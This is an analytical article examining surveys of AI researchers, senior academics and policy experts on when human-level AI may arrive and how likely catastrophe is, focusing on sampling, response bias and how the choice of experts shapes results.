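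Gruetzemacher and colleagues' data are more informative but still inconclusive. The Prague attendees' dates for a 10% and a 90% chance were closer together, which the researchers interpreted as lower uncertainty, and this might suggest better knowledge. In three of the five cases, however, the interval between those dates was shorter by almost the same proportion as the time until the 50% date. Halving the time until every date also halves the intervals between them, so in those cases the narrower range adds nothing to the finding that the dates were earlier. The groups' agreement about the coming decade also counts somewhat against the Prague attendees having known more about existing systems, though they could still have known more about later obstacles.

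The 2018 survey included four questions about events that might happen within about three years, such as the arrival of fully self-driving cars by the end of 2021. Comparing the two conferences' scores on these questions would have directly tested which group judged the near future better, though only roughly, since there were just four. In 2019 some of the outcomes were still unknown, so Gruetzemacher and colleagues only flagged the 41 of 157 experts who had given any of these events a probability of 0% or 100%. The gap between the conferences was nearly as large after allowing for this.

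To separate selection from learning, researchers would have to survey people before they enter AGI research and again afterward. If people already expected AGI sooner than other researchers did before they entered the field, selection would explain the difference. Surveying the same people twice is feasible, since Baobao Zhang and colleagues did it with authors from the 2016 ESPAI for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The surveys of AGI conferences questioned people only once, so they can measure the gap but can't show whether selection or learning caused it.

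If the attendees had always been optimists about AGI, their agreement would be weaker evidence for their forecasts. The forecasts could still be right, because people who correctly expect AGI have a good reason to work on it.

### What the old forecasts are still good for

Language models now pass for human in conversation and do far better than a third grader on school exams, well before the 2009 attendees' median dates of 2040 and 2030 for these milestones. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* describes those attendees as probably highly selected for optimism, and AI Impacts expected predictions from AI and AGI researchers to be too early "by roughly decades". But the median dates for these two milestones were too late, so moving them later to correct for selection would have increased the error.

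This is limited evidence in favor of the AGI researchers' judgment. It rests on two related milestones and 21 people, and nobody put the same questions to ordinary AI researchers in 2009, so there is no comparison group. Attendees also interpreted "Turing test" differently, and the surveyors encouraged some of them to think of an hour's conversation instead of five minutes. Müller and Bostrom's respondents forecast a broader milestone, competence at most human professions, which includes a good deal of physical work. Their median dates of 2040 to 2050 are still in the future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still lists selection for optimism among the weaknesses of expert surveys, and notes that experts have no track record on AGI itself.

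The comparisons between groups have held up better than the predicted dates. Müller and Bostrom's survey is still good evidence that asking four defensible lists of experts the same questions can produce estimates of the chance of catastrophe from 6% to 24%, regardless of when human-level AI arrives.

These surveys are not a guide to what people working on general AI think now, because the group has changed. In 2012 it was a minority small enough to meet in one place. Grace and colleagues name OpenAI, Meta, DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that now aim to build general or transformative AI. Their employees may have joined as much for the salary or the computing power as because they believed AGI was near, so the gap among them could be larger or smaller than the one measured in Oxford or Prague.

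## Do senior and highly cited researchers answer differently?

Some surveys ask only researchers whom colleagues have honored or whose papers are cited most. Müller and Bostrom did this with the 100 most cited authors. The poll that newspapers have quoted most against fears of AI surveyed fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society for AI researchers. Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, published the poll's results in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016.

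### Eighty fellows, one question

The AAAI gives the title of fellow to people who have made "significant, sustained contributions" to the field, usually over at least ten years. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), the association sent an anonymous survey to 193 fellows on Etzioni's behalf in March 2016, and 80 of them (41%) answered. The survey quoted Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", from science to dealing with other people. Its only question was, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

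| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

A response rate of 41% is high for AI surveys, but 113 fellows did not respond. The share answering "never" among all 193 would be 10% if none of the nonrespondents would have chosen that answer and 69% if all of them would have. The true share is probably much closer to the 25% found among respondents than to either extreme, but it can't be determined from the poll alone.

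### Why a distant date sounded reassuring

Etzioni added the last two rows together, for a total of 92.5%, and described 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon. He argued that if nearly all the experts placed superintelligence beyond that horizon, few of them could see it as a threat. The title of his article said that the experts "don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity".

Etzioni's own view was more moderate than the title. Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, reports that he thought malevolent AI was reasonable to consider over 50 or 100 years, but not urgent. To show how far machines had to go, Etzioni pointed to a contest his institute had run on an eighth-grade science exam. None of the 8,000 teams wrote a program that scored above 60% on the multiple-choice questions. Language models now do such exams easily, so the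 contest was a poor guide to how much progress remained.

Combining the two rows hid a lot of disagreement. "More than 25 years" covers both 2042 and 2500, and Carmichael writes that many fellows would have picked "several centuries from now" if the poll had offered it. The bioethics news site BioEdge later reported that Etzioni had surveyed "members" of the association, a far larger group than the fellows he polled, and that 92% of them thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. That phrase was Etzioni's interpretation and appeared in none of the four answers.

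Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, replied to Etzioni in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review. They mainly objected that Etzioni's poll had not asked about a threat. A person can expect superintelligence in 40 years and also think it dangerous. Russell was an example, having answered "more than 25 years" in the poll. Dafoe and Russell compared Etzioni's reasoning to ignoring climate change because its worst effects are decades away.

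People worried about AI had made a similar argument before the poll. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) predicted that human-level AI would arrive later than AI scientists tended to expect, but still called for safety research to start immediately, arguing that it would take several decades. If the research does take that long, an answer of "more than 25 years" is not very reassuring.

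Dafoe and Russell also pointed out that more than half of the most cited authors who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This is better evidence about danger than Etzioni's poll, but it comes from 29 people, and "on balance bad" covers outcomes much milder than a catastrophe. The same 29 people gave "extremely bad" an average of 8%. Dafoe and Russell remarked that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. That headline would have overstated the result in the other direction, since people can expect something to happen without thinking it inevitable.

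In a response dated November 2, 2016, Etzioni agreed that claims about the risk should rest on data and said his article had offered some. He also apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He did not answer the objection that the poll never asked about a threat.

The poll also can't show that senior researchers are more skeptical than junior ones, because Etzioni asked only fellows. The nearest comparison is the 2016 ESPAI, which opened two months later. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that conference authors gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years. The median author gave only a 10% chance that machines would become vastly better than people within two years after HLMI. Most of these authors would presumably also have answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll.

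None of the fellows chose the first answer, and they were right, because its ten-year period ended in March 2026 without a machine that met Bostrom's definition. The 25-year mark falls in 2041.

### Seniority within the ESPAI list

ESPAI allows a cleaner comparison because junior and senior authors come from the same list and answer the same questions. But senior authors reply less often. In 2023, those with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the overall rate, so only about one in ten of them answered. Non-respondents in the 2016 wave were also more senior, averaging 4,528 citations and 11.1 years in the field, compared with 2,740 citations and 8.6 years for respondents.

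In 2023, Grace and colleagues compared the share of respondents in different groups who gave at least a 5% probability to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome of HLMI, such as human extinction.

| Group of respondents | Share giving at least 5% to "extremely bad" |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 57.8% |
| 100 or more citations | 62.3% |
| 1,000 or more citations | 59.0% |
| 10,000 or more citations | 56.3% |
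| Started PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
| Started PhD by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Started PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| 5 or more years in current field | 54.4% |
| 10 or more years in current field | 51.4% |
| 20 or more years in current field | 48.0% |

The groups overlap, so a professor with 12,000 citations who started a PhD in 2000 counts in all six of the citation and PhD rows. The share of respondents who gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome on the scale of extinction hardly varies with citations, and is 1.5 points below the average in the most cited group. It falls with each step up in time in the field. Among people with 20 or more years, it is nearly ten points below the average but still almost half.

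Grace and colleagues do not report the size of each group. If fewer than about 100 respondents had spent 20 years in their field, chance alone could explain the ten-point gap. The citation and experience results also seem to conflict. Respondents with 100 or more citations are more worried than average, so those with fewer must be less worried. But respondents with five or more years in their field are less worried than average, so those with less experience must be more worried. Newcomers usually have few citations, so one would expect the two groups to answer similarly. Some of the pattern may be noise, or the rows may be based on different subsets of respondents.

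The low response from senior authors has little effect on the overall figure, but it could make the figure for senior authors themselves misleading. If authors with 1,000 or more citations are 20% of the list but only 14% of respondents, weighting them back up to 20% would move the overall share who gave at least a 5% chance from 57.8% to 57.9%. That assumes the highly cited authors who didn't respond think like those who did. If only 40% of those nonrespondents would have given at least a 5% chance, instead of 59%, the share for the whole list would be about 54%, but the share for highly cited authors would fall from 59% to 42%.

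### How large a gap in dates could ESPAI have missed?

Grace and colleagues also divided 2023 respondents into four bands by citations, and separately by time in the field, and compared their HLMI forecasts. They found no significant effect of either, but each band had only 36 to 65 people.

The size of gap that such bands could reveal depends on how widely individual answers vary. The comparison between the 2022 and 2023 waves gives a rough idea. Among people who answered in years, the average forecast for HLMI came 12.5 years sooner in 2023, with a 95% interval from 7.6 to 17.4 years, based on 875 people in 2023 and about 230 in 2022. An interval of that width implies that individual answers have a standard deviation *s* of about 34 years, after setting aside the most extreme ones. To have a four-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant difference between two groups of *n*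 people each, the true difference has to be about

2.8 × *s* × √(2/*n*).

With 55 people in each group, this is 2.8 × 34 × √(2/55), or about 18 years. For the two smallest bands, with 36 and 48 people, it is about 21 years.

The 2023 forecast for HLMI was only 24 years away. If the most senior quarter of the field had expected HLMI in 2060 and the most junior quarter in 2047, the survey would have had about an even chance of missing the difference. That 13-year gap is as large as the headline shift in the forecast between 2022 and 2023. So the finding of no significant effect rules out a very large difference between senior and junior researchers, but not one of ten years.

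The 2016 data are somewhat more informative because Grace and colleagues included everyone's citations and seniority in one regression instead of splitting people into bands. Neither measure predicted HLMI dates. For a researcher one standard deviation above average in seniority, the estimate was compatible with a forecast anywhere from 15% shorter to 42% longer than the average researcher's. If the average researcher expected HLMI in 40 years, the senior one could have expected it in 34 to 57 years. The corresponding range for citations was 28 to 47 years. The same regression showed a large difference by the region where people had studied, so it could detect gaps that were big enough.

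### Reasons to ask only eminent researchers

One argument for sampling elite researchers is that experience gives them better judgment. Researchers with 30 years in AI have watched several confident forecasts fail, while a student who started in 2020 has seen little except rapid progress. ESPAI's veterans were less worried, which fits this argument, but they may also be slow to change their minds. Scientific judgment may not carry over to forecasting either. Grace and colleagues mention a long-running study in which experts forecast politics less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did.

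Another argument for favoring senior researchers is that they may have broader experience. HLMI requires machines to do everything from surgery to mathematics, and someone who has worked on robots, language and planning may see obstacles that a specialist overlooks. In 2023 the median ESPAI respondent had spent only five years in their main area. A large sample can partly make up for narrow experience, because specialists' errors partly cancel out when averaged, unless they all make the same mistake.

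Eminent researchers also have influence. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) treats Russell's *Human Compatible* as important partly because of its author, since it showed that top scientists thought AI safety worth a book. Asterisk's *Why Worry?* lists events that brought AI risk to wide attention, including a *Time* cover, remarks by the British prime minister, and public statements by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. This influence is a good reason to survey eminent researchers, because their views help predict what governments will hear from scientists, but it has no bearing on whether their forecasts are right.

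### Reasons to doubt them

The practical objection to surveying only eminent researchers is that there are few of them. The AAAI's list of fellows had 193 names, so a survey that needs many more respondents has to include other researchers, as the association's own survey did in 2025.

Eminence takes time to earn, so eminent researchers' knowledge may be out of date. Most fellows in 2016 had probably started the work that earned them the title by about 2006. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, did not take over the field until after 2012. Many fellows had built their careers on other methods, such as logic or hand-written rules, and had intellectual and personal reasons to doubt that neural networks would get very far. Senior researchers also often supervise experiments that their students run, so they may learn what the newest systems can do later than their students.

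Citation counts also favor researchers with longer careers. A researcher who publishes two papers a year, each cited ten times a year from then on, has about 10 × *n*² citations after *n* years. That researcher reaches 1,000 citations after ten years and 10,000 after about 32, even if the work gets no better. In a subfield where papers get three times as many citations, the same researcher would reach 1,000 in less than six years. A threshold of 1,000 citations therefore selects for long careers and popular subfields as well as for good research.

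Another worry is that the 20 fellows who answered "never" may fit a "law" proposed by the writer Arthur C. Clarke. He wrote that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is possible, he is almost certainly right, and when he says it is impossible, he is very probably wrong. Slate Star Codex applies this, half in jest, to Russell's book. Dafoe and Russell give the real example of Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who in September 1933 called the idea of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

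Dafoe and Russell chose their example because it was a famous mistake, so it does not show how often eminent scientists are wrong when they call something impossible. Still, "never" is a much stronger claim than "not for a long time", and the poll did not ask the fellows for their reasons. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* calls it surprising that AI researchers would say such machines are impossible, and cites a 2016 report from Stanford's AI100 project as an example. Etzioni co-wrote that report, so it and his poll are not entirely independent evidence of what senior researchers thought.

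### When the most eminent disagree

Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio have publicly warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and LeCun has dismissed the idea. All three made their names with neural networks, so their disagreement can't come from one side's ignorance of them or loyalty to an older method.

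A survey of Hinton, Bengio and LeCun would find that 67% were worried. If LeCun didn't reply, the result would be 100%, and if either Hinton or Bengio didn't reply, it would be 50%. A longer list reduces this problem but does not remove it. Of the 100 most cited authors, 29 answered Müller and Bostrom's survey, so each accounted for 3.4 percentage points of that group's result. Each of Etzioni's 80 fellows accounted for 1.25. Eminent skeptics sometimes choose not to respond, as Dietterich, a former AAAI president, did with ESPAI.

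Lists of famous names compiled to win an argument are even weaker evidence. In 2015 Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* answered one writer's list of unworried experts with a list of prestigious researchers who were worried. The second list included only researchers who had made several strong statements about extreme risk or the near arrival of superintelligence. It showed that such people existed, which some had doubted, but not what share of leading researchers agreed with them. Etzioni's poll avoided that problem by surveying AAAI fellows, whom the AAAI had chosen for their research rather than their opinions about superintelligence.

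## What happens when the survey reaches beyond machine learning authors?

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, was invited to take ESPAI. She told Scientific American that the survey's list of conferences still left out the main ones on AI and ethics, such as FAccT, which covers fairness, accountability and transparency. She did not take the survey, because she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. Other teams have used wider lists, and some have surveyed quite different people. Their results can seem to contradict ESPAI's, most sharply on human extinction.

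### Four years of preprints

A team at University College London (UCL) built the widest list for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). They found no existing list of AI researchers, so they made one from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. They collected papers filed under artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, or computation and language between January 2020 and February 2024. The 43,325 papers had 165,226 different authors. In June 2024 the team emailed a random sample of 99,516 of them.

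arXiv does not require peer review, so someone whose only paper was rejected by NeurIPS could still be on this list. Vision and language researchers qualified without publishing at a general machine learning conference, as did scientists in other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it. Using four years of papers instead of one also reduced the advantage of people who publish every year, but made the list less current.

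Women made up 18% of the 4,260 people in the final analysis, compared with 6% to 7% of the 2023 ESPAI respondents. Three-quarters said their job mostly involved AI, another fifth said "somewhat", and 32 people said it did not involve AI at all. The team had chosen arXiv partly because researchers in companies and the public sector use it, but 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organizations.

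These researchers were much more positive about AI than the British public. Only 9% thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% in a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics. Two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects. Asked about AGI, which the team did not define, 51% agreed that it was inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither.

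The UCL team wanted to hear from people journalists seldom quote. Its first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), called for more research into the opinions of the wider AI research community, whose views "are currently drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people" (quoted in Tech Brew, 2025).

### Members, presenters and professors

Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard widened the pool by using AI papers from Web of Science, a database of journals and conference proceedings. They wrote only to each paper's corresponding author, the person who handles inquiries about it, and about 8%, or 2,352 people, replied. The researchers grouped them by how much risk and benefit they saw in AI. The largest group, 41%, saw a lot of both, compared with 21% of the public. Another 21% were simply positive, compared with 4% of the public. Asking people to choose between optimism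 and worry would misrepresent the largest group.

The AAAI surveyed its own community for a 2025 report. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 475 members responded, and 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. This is compatible with the UCL survey, in which 51% called AGI inevitable, since someone can expect AGI to arrive through methods not yet invented. The AAAI result is hard to apply to later years because developers keep changing their methods, and the wording leaves each respondent to decide which changes still count as "current approaches".

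The AAAI survey also found that 77% of respondents would prioritize designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly, while 23% would do the reverse. This doesn't show that 77% oppose building AGI, because respondents who wanted both still had to choose one.

For its 2025 comparison of "AI experts" with the American public, Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 experts who lived in the United States and had been authors or presenters at AI conferences. Including presenters brought in people who speak about AI without writing research papers. The experts were more optimistic than the public, but both groups wanted more regulation. The findings about experts apply only to those living in the United States.

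Professors are easier to list than researchers because universities publish their names. In 2023 the Generation Lab, an American polling firm, surveyed just over 200 computer science professors. A list of professors leaves out the doctoral students and company staff who write many of the papers at AI conferences. It can also include specialists in databases or networks who have little special knowledge of AI.

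In 2017, Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, surveyed AI researchers, roboticists and lay readers. Both groups of specialists expected human-level machines decades later than the lay readers did. A survey at that time that counted interested outsiders as experts would therefore have produced an earlier forecast.

### Three percent and five percent

The UCL team asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The researchers sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth, at 3.4%. Eight months earlier, ESPAI respondents had given a median probability of 5% to human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

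Most of this apparent conflict comes from the surveys asking different questions, since a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something else. Similarly, the UCL figure for jobs doesn't mean that 93% of AI researchers are unconcerned about unemployment.

Katja Grace would probably have expected a result like UCL's. She writes in her FAQ for AI Impacts that, in her experience, AI researchers commonly express more concern about problems other than extinction. She also warns that ESPAI's questions combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to extinction itself. Some respondents wrote in that they had other disasters in mind. A headline about a "5% risk of extinction" therefore overstates what the median respondent said.

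The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the UCL team drew its categories. The team had separate categories for alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems do what people want (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives 12% at most, and less if some answers fell into more than one category. Some of the vaguer answers have little to do with extinction, so the share of answers about AI escaping human control is probably well below 12%. But the team did combine neighboring categories elsewhere, grouping malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use into a single cluster with nearly 25% of the answers. In its article, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation acknowledges that more people worried about control or alignment than about existential risk.

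The difference between the two lists explains much less. Among UCL respondents who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% gave existential risk as their worry, compared with 1% of those who thought it was not. (The paper labels this worry "existential risk/alignment", though the percentages fit existential risk alone.) So even if everyone on the ESPAI list thought AGI was inevitable, the UCL question would probably have produced a figure near 5%. The share of UCL respondents with this worry was also about the same in universities and in industry. The ESPAI median stayed at 5% or above when the team expanded its list from two venues to six. Neither team has tested the effect of the lists directly by putting its question to the other's list.

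The surveys also differed in how hard the researchers worked to get replies.

| | ESPAI 2023 | UCL 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that put a person on the list | Six venues, 2022 | Four arXiv categories, January 2020 to February 2024 |
| Emails sent | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Payment | $50 | None |
| Reminders | At least four | Two |
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 (16%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Reached the end | About 2,640 (13%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
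| Included in the results | 2,778 (14%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

The percentages in the table are shares of all emails sent, so that the two columns are comparable. ESPAI's published rate of 15% leaves out emails that bounced. UCL's published rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, while the 4% that Grace cites counts only those in the final analysis. On any of these measures, ESPAI's rate was between two and just over three times as high as UCL's. The real gap may be a little smaller, because the UCL team did not report how many emails bounced, and addresses on papers from 2020 are more likely to no longer work.

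Response bias would have to be extreme to account for the findings of either survey. If 10% of the people on the UCL list would have named existential risk, they would have had to reply at only about a third of the rate of everyone else to produce the 3.4% found among respondents. In ESPAI, 58% of respondents gave a chance of at least 5% to an "extremely bad" outcome. If the true share on the list were 30%, people who held that view would have had to reply at more than three times the rate of the others. The biggest difference in response that the ESPAI team measured between groups, the shortfall of people from industry, was smaller than that. Opinions could affect replies more than employment does, so some bias in either survey is likely, but the difference in the questions explains the findings more simply.

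### The dispute over the UCL list

According to the AI Impacts blog, Grace criticized the UCL team's survey in October 2025 for its 4% response rate and the lack of transparency in how the team chose its list. She also objected that the team did not appear to report efforts to reduce or measure nonresponse bias and had apparently excluded 20% of the completed surveys.

The March 2026 paper describes only part of its sampling method. It names the four arXiv categories and the dates, and it says that the team invited a random selection of the authors. It does not say whether the 43,325 papers were everything in the four categories or a selection from them, or how the team found nearly 100,000 email addresses. An outsider could therefore repeat the steps it describes but could not rebuild the list the team drew from. O'Donovan and colleagues call their approach a "purposive, convenience" sample,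 which is an odd description of a random draw. It would make sense if they first took whatever papers and addresses they could get, then drew at random from those.

O'Donovan and colleagues sent two reminders to reduce nonresponse but did not compare respondents with nonrespondents. They warn that the people who chose to reply are unlikely to be perfectly representative. They kept only completed surveys whose respondents had clicked "yes" on a consent form, which apparently removed 1,058 of the 5,318 people who finished. That is a surprisingly high number of people to answer a whole questionnaire without agreeing to take part.

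The UCL researchers criticize ESPAI for asking for probabilities, which they say treats the researchers surveyed as having privileged knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain and divided those researchers are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They add that the organization running the survey focuses on existential risk. The complaint about hidden disagreement applies more to a headline median than to the survey, since Grace and colleagues publish how widely the answers vary. But a questionnaire that asks everyone about extinction can't show how many would have raised the subject themselves.

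ESPAI is the better source for how many researchers think extinction is a real possibility, because it asked them, while the UCL survey is better evidence of what is on their minds. The UCL survey goes further and concludes that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. That is hard to reconcile with its finding that half of the respondents thought AGI was inevitable, even allowing for different definitions of AGI.

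### When the experts are policy people

In 2026 two American think tanks published surveys of "experts" about AI, most of whom worked in foreign policy or national security. One article, Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, identifies its respondents as foreign policy experts in the text but not in the title.

*How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Brandt and Segal) reports the full results of a survey that the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a membership organization, emailed between April and June 2026 to its individual and corporate members and to members of a network of foreign policy institutes in other countries. CFR received 362 responses, 237 of them covering every section. Of the 232 people who gave their professional field, 17% (about 39 people) said AI or computer science research. On a five-point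 scale, 39% rated their familiarity with technical developments in AI at four or five, and 73% gave one of those ratings for their familiarity with international relations.

This is a sensible group to ask about treaties, and more than 80% expected little coherence in how countries govern AI in 2035. They are less obviously qualified to answer another main question, whether the ability to build the most advanced AI would stay with two or three developers or spread to dozens. Brandt and Segal suggest that the answer depends partly on a technical question, whether scaling laws hold, meaning whether more data and computing power will keep producing better models. Respondents split 46% to 54% on how widely the ability would spread, with few near the middle.

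The split also depended on age. Only 32% of the 95 respondents aged 65 or older expected concentration, against 53% of the 64 aged 50 to 64 and 61% of the 65 aged 35 to 49, for an overall figure of 46%. If the youngest of these groups had had 95 respondents and the oldest 65, with the same opinions in each group, the overall figure would have been 50%, and the small majority expecting AI to spread would have disappeared. CFR describes its results as the expectations of experts rather than a representative sample, but they still depend on which experts belong to CFR.

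The other survey, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, covers 111 national security professionals who responded between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Nearly half had worked in the Department of Defense and a third in the Executive Office of the President. Although 93% had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy, this doesn't mean they had built or studied AI systems. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who worked on the survey, said her institute had found this group very difficult to reach in the past. Their beliefs are worth surveying because they advise on or make decisions about military AI.

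The security professionals' median best guess for the arrival of AGI was 2032. Forty percent of them gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million or more people by 2050. In ESPAI, 58% of AI researchers gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, but that question had no deadline and gave human extinction as its example. The security professionals considered a smaller disaster over a shorter period, so the two percentages do not show which group is more worried.

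The foreword to the full report, by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), describes these people inconsistently. It first distinguishes them from researchers, but later calls them "the community closest to this technology", a phrase that better describes the people who build it. It also says the sample size was meant to ensure that "our audience was not overly biased in either direction", but sample size can't prevent that kind of bias. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the survey and was a partner in it. If invitees knew this, those worried about AI might have been more likely to accept.

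Mauro (2026) writes in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that, at the report's launch, one of its authors said respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. But in the institute's published summary, only 33% of respondents expected AI to escape control within ten years with no way to regain it.

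The survey's question about biological weapons gives a hint of how much the choice of experts matters. Seventy percent of respondents said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons development or will do so within two to three years. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told the launch event that this was more agreement than she usually hears from people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. Her comparison is based on conversations, not a second survey. Security professionals may know more about who would want such weapons, while laboratory scientists may know more about how hard they are to make, so surveying only one group would miss part of what determines the risk.

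## Are researchers at the leading AI companies missing from these surveys?

Surveys of conference authors probably include few researchers from most frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Many are missing from the contact lists because some labs publish little at the conferences where survey teams collect names. Those who are listed may be less likely to reply, as people in industry generally are. The evidence on how their views differ comes mainly from one set of interviews and one company's poll of its own staff.

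### How much the labs publish

The leading AI companies differ widely in how much they publish. For 2020 to March 2025, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts 969 generative AI papers from Google and DeepMind combined, 64 from OpenAI and 62 from Anthropic. These counts are author-adjusted, presumably so that a paper written with outside partners does not count in full.

Google produced about 185 papers a year, while OpenAI and Anthropic produced about 24 a year between them. The five conferences on the ESPAI list published 12,026 papers in 2024, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026). If all 24 OpenAI and Anthropic papers appeared at those conferences, with ten different authors each, they would put 240 people on a list of 20,000, or 1.2%. The real share could be higher, because the count leaves out research on other subjects and some company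 papers have dozens of authors. It could also be lower, because many of the 24 papers probably never appeared at a conference.

OpenAI presents much of its work in web articles. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a study of how the company writes about ethics, gathered 424 of its web articles from 2015 to 2025 and 180 research publications. An employee whose work appears only in a web article is on neither the ESPAI list nor University College London's longer list of preprint authors.

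Anthropic had only 62 papers, but they averaged 131 citations each, compared with 72 for Google's. A list of the most cited authors might therefore include a larger share of Anthropic's researchers than a list of everyone who published.

Google DeepMind has also become more restrictive. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had imposed a six-month embargo on certain papers and required researchers to get several approvals before publishing (*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025). The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists (*DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, The Next Web, 2025). Some of them said the company had held back work in which Google's models did worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's (*Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for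 competitive advantage*, Sherwood News). All three accounts rely on the same newspaper story, so they do not confirm one another.

A six-month embargo distorts a survey's list less than a refusal to publish does. A researcher who finishes a paper every year still publishes one every year, so the embargo mostly changes which year's list includes that person. A paper that never comes out can remove its authors from the list altogether. If the company does hold back unflattering results, the researchers most likely to be missing are those who study the models' failures, and nobody knows whether they are more or less worried than their colleagues.

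These limits came too late to affect the 2023 ESPAI, which used papers from 2022, but they could affect any survey that uses papers from 2025 or later. Google has the most authors of any frontier lab, so a fall in its output would affect the list more than a similar fall at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Fewer replies from industry

In the 2023 ESPAI, people in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, which implies that just under 10% of people in industry who received the invitation replied. Of every 100 people who received it, 15 replied and 85 did not. If people in industry were 20% of the nonrespondents, or 17 people, they would be 12.2% of the respondents, or about 1.8 people. About 1.8 of 18.8 people in industry would then have replied, compared with 16% of everyone else. The rate for industry is the same whatever share one assumes.

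The comparison does not show why people in industry replied less often. Company researchers are often well paid, so the $50 payment may have tempted them less. Some may also have worried about discussing their field with outsiders.

The shortfall has a small effect on the overall results. In the example, people in industry make up 19% of the list and 12% of respondents. If their views on some question differed from everyone else's by 20 points, the survey's result would be off by 1.3 points.

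The ESPAI team also found the same median probability of extinction, 5%, among respondents in industry and in academia. The industry median may not reflect views at frontier labs, because "industry" also covers banks, carmakers, chip designers and small start-ups. OpenAI and Anthropic publish little, so their staff were probably a small part of the industry group.

A small group can hold extreme views without moving a median much. On the ESPAI question about "extremely bad" outcomes, Grace and colleagues report that 38% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, so 62% gave less. Suppose the industry group had the same spread of answers, apart from some frontier-lab staff, all certain of catastrophe. The group's median would stay below 10% until those staff made up about 19% of the group, since 0.62 × 0.81 is about 0.5. If lab staff are a smaller share than that, equal medians are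 compatible with almost any opinion inside the labs.

### Twenty-five interviews

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people to find out how lab researchers think. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. They were mainly about the "intelligence explosion", a scenario in which AI systems design better AI systems, each generation faster than the last, until the process no longer needs people.

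Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, or about 14%, nearly the same rate as in ESPAI. Seven of the 25 had written papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI. Eight came from workshops at NeurIPS and ICLR. The other ten came through the interviewers' professional contacts or recommendations from earlier participants, whom the interviewers had asked to suggest people who might disagree with them.

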